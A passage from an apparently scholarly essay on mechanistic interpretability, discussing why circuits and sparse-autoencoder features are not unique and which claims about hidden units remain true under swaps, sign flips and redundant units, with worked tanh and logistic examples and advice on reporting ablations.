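Other researchers have searched whole language models for circuits made of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something from the other. They penalised each new search for reusing connections from earlier circuits. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, got every test sentence right with all other connections set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, compared with about 46 expected for two random sets of these sizes. Across 20 searches that had no penalty and differed only in their starting points, just 20 connections appeared in every circuit.

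These figures may exaggerate how different the circuits are. Removing the first circuit from the full model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. Either the 96 shared connections matter most, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. The first explanation has some support, since three recurring connections reached 86.7% accuracy by themselves, and the circuits averaged only 52.3% without them. But when Chen and colleagues split the task into its two sentence patterns, they found good circuits for each pattern that used none of the three. They conclude that each circuit is meaningful, but is only one of many ways the model can do the task.

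Circuits with different parts may also describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but the connections specific to one frequency group also helped with the others. In four of the five models, a core shared by most groups was enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and their method detected that difference.

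Their result does not hold for every task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found for one variant of a task often failed on another, which suggests that the model handles the variants differently. To tell whether two circuits describe one mechanism or two, researchers therefore have to test each circuit on the other's inputs as well as compare the circuits' parts.

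### Units learned by sparse autoencoders

Some researchers hoped that the features of sparse autoencoders, each of which corresponds to a direction in activation space, would be the network's true building blocks. If so, different autoencoders trained on the same network should learn the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. Because the features have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose found the best one-to-one matching between the two autoencoders. The usual training method fixes the length of each feature's output vector, which removes the scaling symmetry of ReLU units. Even after accounting for both symmetries, only 42% of the features had a close counterpart. For larger autoencoders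 trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Some of the features without a counterpart were easy to interpret, so an interpretable feature will not necessarily reappear in another training run. An older autoencoder design gave more consistent results.

The features also depend on the size of the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that larger autoencoders contain features that smaller ones lack, and features that combine several simpler ones. A small autoencoder might learn three colours and three shapes, while a larger one learns nine combinations such as "blue square". In a real case, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task.

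Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions. As a group, these features also covered much the same region of activation space in each run, so the autoencoders seem to have used different axes for a shared region, similar to the rotations in factor analysis.

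### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical parameter, to be estimated from data and reported with its uncertainty. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans detected responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Interpretability methods can be tested in a similar way on networks with random weights. In one of the paper's tests, a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of the language model BERT. The classifier beat random guessing at every layer, but its accuracy was not significantly better at any layer than with randomly reinitialised copies of the model.

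Under this proposal, the researcher first chooses a set of questions about the network, a set of admissible explanations and a measure of error. The questions can include what would happen after an intervention. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error,

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The task is identifiable if a single explanation minimises L, apart from symmetries that the researcher has agreed to ignore, such as renumbering.

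The paper illustrates this with a tiny network. Its input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1. A candidate explanation is a set of units that matter, with the others assumed to be always 0.

| | Output if X = 1 | Output if X = 0 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Only A matters" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
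| "Only B matters" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "A and B matter" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Neither matters" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the questions cover only ordinary inputs, three of the explanations are perfect. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't settle the choice between "only A" and "only B", because the two units are interchangeable. This part of the ambiguity most resembles label switching, but a researcher who treats those two explanations as the same still has to decide between one unit and two. The interventions in the last two columns rule out both one-unit explanations, leaving only "A and B matter". Adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations or leave it unchanged.

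In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations. Until someone finds those interventions, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that hasn't been ruled out. In this case, that means reporting that either unit is sufficient. Stephens similarly analysed the two competing descriptions of the galaxies separately instead of averaging them.

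Joshi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the theory of causation. They point out that evidence often identifies only a class of explanations rather than a single one. If changing a set of units S changes the output, then intervening on S is sufficient to affect the behaviour. Calling S "the mechanism" also implies that S is necessary for the behaviour and that no other set would do, but neither follows from the experiment. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

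They also argue that different purposes require different degrees of uniqueness. Separating inputs into two classes with a linear rule only requires knowing the activations up to an invertible linear transformation. Steering a model's behaviour may require the right subspace, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires the right individual elements. By this standard, the reproducible regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found might be good enough for steering, even though the individual features would not be for editing.

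### Whether uniqueness is too much to ask

One reply to these findings is that a network can have several true descriptions. For example, the XOR unit's activation is above −0.003 exactly when the inputs are not both 1, and above 0.321 exactly when both are 0. These descriptions conflict only if someone claims that one of them is the single step the unit performs. It would be more accurate to say that the activation falls as more of the inputs are 1, which covers both. Likewise, two separate groups of neurons can each flip an answer.

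Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) hold in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that accounts in terms of neurons, features, circuits or whole populations of units are "not mutually exclusive", and that an explanation can remain stable at a higher level while the components that carry it out change. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

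The reply works less well when the rival explanations disagree about something that matters. Someone who believed only A matters in the tiny network would expect disabling A to force the output to 0, but B would still copy the input. The explanation predicts every ordinary output correctly but is wrong about the effect of disabling A, so even a pragmatist should reject it. Joshi and colleagues make the same objection to judging explanations purely by their practical success, since explanations that do equally well on today's tests may not do equally well on new inputs or interventions.

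A reasonable standard would therefore require only that all the explanations that pass testing give the same answer to the question at hand, even if more than one explanation remains. The 24 interpretations of the XOR circuit differ on which first-layer unit is the NAND gate, but in all of them one of the two units is NAND and the other is NOR.

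## Which claims about hidden units survive

Claims about hidden units can meet the same standard as the interpretations of the XOR circuit did, except that the alternatives are equivalent networks rather than rival interpretations. A claim about the hidden units that compute a function is well defined only if it is invariant, meaning that it is true of every network in the equivalence class or of none. If it is true of only some of them, knowing the function completely would not be enough to tell whether the claim is true.

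### Functions and stored files

This test applies to claims about functions. A claim about a named unit in one stored file, such as the finding that removing only neuron L2:5664 changes little in Llama-3.1-8B, is still meaningful as a claim about that file.

A problem arises when a researcher treats such a report as evidence about what the model has learned. Lee and Kondor (2026) point out in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that working with a single checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) does not make its coordinates an intrinsic part of the information it represents. Joshi and colleagues describe a related proposal by Barbiero and colleagues, who define interpretability through symmetries. If two internal descriptions are transformations of each other and produce the same behaviour, any difference between the resulting explanations comes from the interpreter's choice of description,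 not from the model.

Joshi and colleagues have two reservations about that proposal. It does not explain how violating a symmetry leads to concrete failures, and focusing on symmetries that people find natural may hide structure that matters. The ablation results below show one such failure. The second reservation is a good reason not to discard claims that fail the test, since they may still be true of a file and useful.

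### Swaps and sign flips

The network 2 tanh(3x + 1) − tanh(x − 2) has eight equivalent versions. In each version, the "steep unit" computes tanh(3x + 1) or its negative, and the "shallow unit" computes tanh(x − 2) or its negative. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, looking for a unit that detects whether x is positive.

Claims about "unit 2" fail when the units swap places, and replacing the number with a description does not always fix this. "The steep unit fires for large x" holds in only four rows of the earlier table, because a flipped steep unit fires for small x. Even "some unit fires for large x" fails in rows 4 and 8, where both units are negative for large x.

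Lists of top-activating examples, which researchers often use to work out what a unit detects, have the same problem. The steep unit's top-activating input is 2 in half of the rows and −2 in the others, and its correlation with the concept "x is positive" is correspondingly 0.73 or −0.73.

Several standard scores also depend on the sign. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that many methods for labelling neurons search a list of concepts for the one most similar to the neuron's activations, and differ in how they measure similarity. One measure, AUROC, is the probability that an input with the concept activates the neuron more than an input without it. Flipping the steep unit's sign changes its AUROC from 1 to 0 and reduces its accuracy, with positive activations counted as detections, from 80% to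 20%.

A researcher can repair both scores by taking the larger of s and 1 − s. Precision, the share of detections that contain the concept, is harder to repair. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, 5% of inputs contain the concept, the 5% with the highest activations count as detections, and 3% fall in both groups, so the precision is 60%. After a flip, the detections would be the 5% of inputs that previously had the lowest activations. The precision could then be anything from 0% to 40%, depending on how many of the remaining inputs with the concept are among them.

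The simplest remedy is to score every concept against both signs of the unit. Under Yan and colleagues' bound, 10,000 test inputs are enough to estimate the accuracy of 1,000 concepts at once to within 0.023, with 95% confidence. Testing both signs doubles the number of candidates but only widens the margin to 0.024.

One can also describe both ends of a unit's range. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) does this for a gated neuron that reaches +2.76 on code with comparison and negation operators, and −4.53 on a sentence about something that did not happen until 1817. In an equivalent network with the neuron's sign flipped, the two descriptions would swap, but the pair would stay the same. The top-activating examples alone would have missed the negative response, which is the stronger of the two.

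Other claims hold in all eight rows. The steep unit always contributes 2 tanh(3x + 1) to the output, because a flip reverses the signs of both its activation and its outgoing weight. The claim "the steep unit raises the output when x is large" is therefore invariant, although "the steep unit fires when x is large" is not. The absolute correlation of 0.73 is also invariant, as is the claim that some unit computes tanh(3x + 1) up to sign.

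Distances between inputs in activation space survive too. The steep and shallow units have activations of 0.762 and −0.964 at x = 0, and 1.000 and 0 at x = 2. The distance between these two points is

√((1.000 − 0.762)² + (0 + 0.964)²) ≈ 0.99.

Swapping the units reorders the two squares, and flipping a unit changes the sign of a difference before squaring, so neither affects the result.

### Why the ablation value matters

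If an ablation replaces a unit's activation h with the value v, and the unit's outgoing weight is a, the output of a network with one hidden layer changes by

a(v − h).

In an equivalent tanh network with the unit's sign flipped, the activation is −h and the outgoing weight is −a. Using the same v there changes the output by

−a(v + h) = a(−v − h).

The two changes are equal only if v = 0, so zero is the only fixed value for which ablation passes the test. For example, setting the steep unit to 0.5 lowers the output at x = 0 by 0.52 in some versions and by 2.52 in others.

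Mean ablation replaces h with its average m over a chosen set of inputs. Flipping the unit's sign also flips the sign of this average, so the change is −a(−m + h) = a(m − h), the same as before the flip.

A logistic unit's activation lies between 0 and 1, and a flip turns h into 1 − h and a into −a, while the next bias absorbs the difference. Ablating the flipped unit to v therefore changes the output by

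−a(v − (1 − h)) = a(1 − v − h).

Zeroing the flipped unit (v = 0) produces a change of a(1 − h), the same as setting the original unit to 1. Zeroing the original unit produces a change of −ah, so zero ablation fails. Mean ablation passes because the flipped unit's mean is 1 − m, and setting the unit to that value again produces a change of a(m − h).

The example network shows how large the difference can be. Let σ be the logistic function. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, a logistic network can compute the same function in the form 4σ(6x + 2) − 2σ(2x − 4) − 1. Flipping its steep unit gives 3 − 4σ(−6x − 2) − 2σ(2x − 4). The table shows the output at x = 0, and the mean is over the five inputs used earlier.

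| Network | Intact | Steep unit set to 0 | Steep unit set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, either sign | 2.487 | 0.964 | 1.283 |
| Logistic | 2.487 | −1.036 | 1.283 |
| Logistic, steep unit flipped | 2.487 | 2.964 | 1.283 |

A researcher using zero ablation would conclude that the unit strongly raises the output at x = 0 in the first logistic network and lowers it in the second. Mean ablation gives the same result in all three networks.

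Some symmetries change a unit's activation from h to ph + q and divide its outgoing weight by p. An ablation is invariant under any such symmetry if its replacement value also changes from v to pv + q. Average activations meet this condition, as do activations taken from another input, as in resampling. The constant that *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) chooses to minimize the model's loss also meets it, provided that constant is unique. Zero meets it only when q = 0, which holds for tanh, ReLU and gated units but not for logistic ones.

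The same reasoning applies to steering, where a researcher scales or shifts an activation instead of replacing it. If a tanh unit has activation h and outgoing weight a, doubling the activation adds ah to the output in both sign-flipped versions of the unit. Adding 1 to the activation changes the output by a in one version and by −a in the other, so an instruction such as "increase this unit by 1" needs a sign convention.

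Passing the test does not make an ablation informative. Zero and mean ablation are both invariant for the gated neurons of Qwen3-0.6B, but they gave very different results for the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected. Setting these neurons to their means over other capital-city questions had almost no effect, unlike zeroing them. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing units did significantly less damage than setting them to their means.

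The claim "removing these neurons changes the answer" is incomplete unless the researcher says what replaced their activations. Yavuz notes that Goodfire's public account of its *Lion King* demonstration doesn't specify this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model's components, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation as a check.

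Mean ablation requires the researcher to choose which inputs to average over. When prompts differ in length and each position has its own mean, the last position of the longest prompt may have only one example. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* observes that the mean is then that prompt's own value, so it still carries information the ablation was supposed to remove.

### When units may be redundant

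In an architecture with more than two hidden units, claims about what a single unit contributes, or about the effect of removing it, fail for the same reason as in the tanh(x) example. Zeroing the first of two steep units lowers the output at x = 0 by 0.76 if their outgoing weights are 1 and 1, and by 5.33 if they are 7 and −5.

Claims about the steep units' total contribution survive, because Farrugia-Roberts's result fixes the sum of their outgoing weights, corrected for signs, at 2. That contribution is 2 tanh(3x + 1), so zeroing all the steep units lowers the output at x = 0 by 1.52 in every version.

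The claim that a steep unit exists also survives, because outgoing weights that add up to 2 must belong to at least one unit. Theiss and colleagues likewise prove that, for all odd activation functions, every feature an irreducible network computes persists, up to a scaling factor, in all the larger networks that the symmetries can produce from it. *Expand-and-Cluster* uses this idea to recover the weights of an unknown network, by training several larger networks to imitate it and clustering their units. If a larger network imitates the original perfectly, each original unit's incoming weights reappear in it, up to sign or scale.

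Claims that no unit does something are less secure. In the two-unit network, the absolute correlations with "x is positive" are 0.73 for the steep unit and 0.78 for the shallow one, so neither correlation exceeds 0.8. Adding an idle unit, tanh(20x − 10), with an outgoing weight of 0 would not change the output, but this unit's correlation with the concept on the five inputs is almost exactly 1. An existence claim is therefore safe only if a unit that the function requires makes it true.

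The idle unit also increases the distance between the inputs x = 0 and x = 2 from 0.99 to 2.23, because its value goes from about −1 to about 1. Suppose a researcher correlates a ReLU network's table of similarities between inputs with a reference table, such as one from brain recordings. Theiss and colleagues show that extra units can bring this correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 without changing the network's function, provided that no input is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights allowed. For ten inputs, 44 extra units are enough.

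They also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the equivalent ReLU network with the smallest sum of squared weights leaves only one possible table. In that network, each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. A researcher who relies on this result has to check that training reached such a solution.

The table collects the results for the example network. "Survives" means that the claim has the same truth value in every version.

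| Claim | Swaps and sign flips only | Redundant units allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 2's activation changes sign at x = 2 | Fails | Fails |
| The steep unit fires for large x | Fails | Fails |
| The steep unit's top-activating input is 2 | Fails | Fails |
| The steep unit's correlation with "x is positive" is 0.73 | Fails | Fails |
| The steep unit's absolute correlation with "x is positive" is 0.73 | Survives | Survives |
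| Some unit computes tanh(3x + 1) up to sign | Survives | Survives |
| No unit has an absolute correlation above 0.8 with "x is positive" | Survives | Fails |
| The steep unit contributes 2 tanh(3x + 1) | Survives | Fails |
| Setting the steep unit to 0 lowers the output at x = 0 by 1.52 | Survives | Fails |
| Setting the steep unit to 0.5 lowers the output at x = 0 by 0.52 | Fails | Fails |
| Inputs 0 and 2 are 0.99 apart in activation space | Survives | Fails |
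| All steep units together contribute 2 tanh(3x + 1) | Survives | Survives |
| Setting all steep units to 0 lowers the output at x = 0 by 1.52 | Survives | Survives |

The middle column applies if the stored network is irreducible and the researcher compares it only with networks of the same size. The right-hand column applies if the stored network has redundant units, or if the claim is meant to cover networks of any size that compute the same function.

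### Other equivalence classes

The results differ for other activation functions. Zhao and colleagues cite a result that the only symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer are swaps and positive rescalings, as long as no two units switch on and off at the same boundary. For these networks, "fires for large x", lists of top-activating examples and the signs of correlations survive in the middle column, but distances fail because they depend on each unit's scale. The condition about boundaries matters because, in the earlier example of inputs on a circle, units for opposite directions shared a boundary, and the same function had two quite different sets of units.

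An even broader class contains all models that give the same outputs, whatever their architecture. Lee and Kondor study the final hidden state, which a model converts into output scores by taking weighted sums. They prove that if two models have final states of the same size and give identical scores on every input, an invertible linear map turns one model's final states into the other's. If the output layer has biases, the map may also add a constant. The theorem requires that the states vary in every direction and that the output layer uses every direction.

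An invertible linear map can mix coordinates. For instance, a model could store h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ instead of h₁ and h₂, and adjust its output weights to compensate. A concept tracked by a single coordinate in one model may therefore be tracked only by a weighted sum of coordinates in the other. The claim that some weighted sum tracks the concept survives, because every weighted sum in one model corresponds to one in the other. This is a reason to use linear probes, which fit such sums. A tanh layer of fixed size can't be mixed this way, but only because h₁ + h₂ is not itself the tanh of a weighted sum of the inputs.

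A similarity measure can also be designed to ignore a chosen class of changes to the hidden units. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* proposes one that compares two inputs by multiplying their activations unit by unit and taking the largest product. For tanh units, swaps, sign flips and exact duplicates do not change this number. Rotations generally change it, and idle units can too.

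### Restoring names with a canonical form

To keep referring to "unit 1", researchers can agree on a rule that picks one weight vector from each orbit. *Clustering in weight space of feedforward nets* (Rüger and Ossen, 1996) gives an efficient algorithm for this and uses the resulting weight vectors for cluster analysis. According to Farrugia-Roberts, the rule Rüger and Ossen published in 1997 flips each unit with a negative bias, then sorts the units in each layer by increasing bias.

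In the example, the steep unit (3, 1, 2) already has a positive bias, so only the shallow unit changes, from (1, −2, −1) to (−1, 2, 1). The biases are now 1 and 2, so the steep unit comes first, which gives row 3 of the earlier table. "Unit 2 fires for large x" is then false. If the rule instead requires positive incoming weights in increasing order, the result is row 5, where unit 2 is the steep unit and the sentence is true. Under a canonical form, a sentence about a numbered unit is either true or false, but which one can depend on the rule, so a report has to name the rule.

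Under Rüger and Ossen's rule, "unit 1" means "the unit whose bias is closest to zero". That description is invariant, but it may refer to quite different units in two similar networks. If two units have biases of 1.00 and 1.01, and a little more training changes them to 1.01 and 1.00, the units swap numbers although the network has hardly changed. Ordering constraints on mixtures fail in the same way, as when one poorly determined component changed the labels of the other galaxy clusters.

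Rüger and Ossen's rule makes each unit's bias positive, so a unit's signs are unstable when its bias is near zero, just as they are near an incoming weight of zero under a rule that makes those weights positive. For example, the rule moves the almost identical units (3, 0.01, 2) and (3, −0.01, 2), where the middle number is the bias, from 0.02 to about 7.2 apart in parameter space. Biases often start at zero, so many units may lie near this boundary early in training. The rule also fails for redundant units, which is why Farrugia-Roberts's algorithm merges duplicates before flipping and sorting.

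In *Symmetries of Neural Networks*, Shalizi wishes for a canonical form that keeps networks close together if their original weights were close. For tanh networks with at least two inputs and two outputs, no rule that selects one of the equivalent versions can do this everywhere. In a network with a single hidden unit, we can gradually rotate the incoming and outgoing weights through 180 degrees while moving the unit's bias from c to −c. Neither set of weights ever becomes zero, so the network stays irreducible, and it ends as the flipped version of the original. A continuous rule would have to flip the unit at every stage or at none, so it would give opposite results for the first and last networks, although they are equivalent and should have the same canonical form.

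It is better to compare two networks by aligning them directly with each other. One can define the distance between them as the smallest distance from the first network to any signed permutation of the second. This distance never changes by more than the weights do, and it is still 0.02 for the two nearly identical units above. With one hidden layer, finding it is an assignment problem like the one for matching units across training runs. The unit names then apply to that pair of networks and don't define a universal "unit 1".

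Another option is to change the architecture so that particular features always land on particular units. Bürgin and colleagues warn that removing the symmetry from the parameters may not be enough to ensure this. Swapping two units might change the network's output on some conceivable inputs but not on those that occur in the data, in which case training would still not favor one arrangement over the other.

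### What a report on a unit should state

Joshi and colleagues recommend that interpretability papers state the quantity to be estimated, the interventions allowed and the equivalence class that the evidence leaves open. For a claim about a single hidden unit, this requires a few details that are easy to supply.

If a claim is about a particular checkpoint, the report should identify that checkpoint exactly and give the unit's layer and number, so that others can repeat the measurement on the same file. If the claim is about the function or the training method, the report should describe the unit by a property that holds across the relevant class.

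A claim about a hidden unit should also give a sign convention if the unit has a sign symmetry. The convention can be "signs as in the released file", or a rule such as making the unit's correlation with the concept positive. The claim also needs a scale convention for gated and ReLU units. Wilam measures how much more strongly a neuron responds to a Python construct, such as a for loop, than to the same word used in another role. It then divides the difference by the neuron's ordinary spread. Multiplying all the neuron's activations by 10 leaves this number unchanged, and multiplying them by −10 changes only its sign.

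Such a number also depends on the test inputs. Wilam therefore asks researchers to describe the population the inputs come from and to draw two samples from it, using the difference between the samples' results to estimate measurement noise. If the unit's activations change less between two checkpoints than they differ between the two samples, the measurement cannot show that training changed the unit. Yan and colleagues address the same problem by resampling the test inputs and reporting a set of possible concepts for each neuron instead of a single label.

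A paper that makes a causal claim about a unit should state the value that replaced the unit's activation and, if that value was an average, which inputs it was computed from. Reporting both zero and mean ablation takes little extra work, and a large difference between the two results, as in Yavuz's experiment, suggests that the unit supplies a nearly constant signal. A paper that claims a unit recurs in another network should also describe the matching method, including whether it used absolute correlations and whether it allowed several units to share a partner, and report how well a rotated baseline did.

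Finally, the researcher should check for redundancy, since this determines which column of the table applies. In a tanh layer, they can look for units that nearly meet one of the four conditions for reducibility. The earlier test of removing a unit and refitting the others' outgoing weights works more generally. If the output recovers, the researcher should report the effect of removing the whole group as well as the single unit.

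For the example network, a complete report could be short: "In the version stored as row 1, unit 1 computes tanh(3x + 1). Replacing its activation with its mean over the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 lowers the network's output at x = 0 from 2.49 to 1.28. The only other unit computes tanh(x − 2), so neither is redundant."
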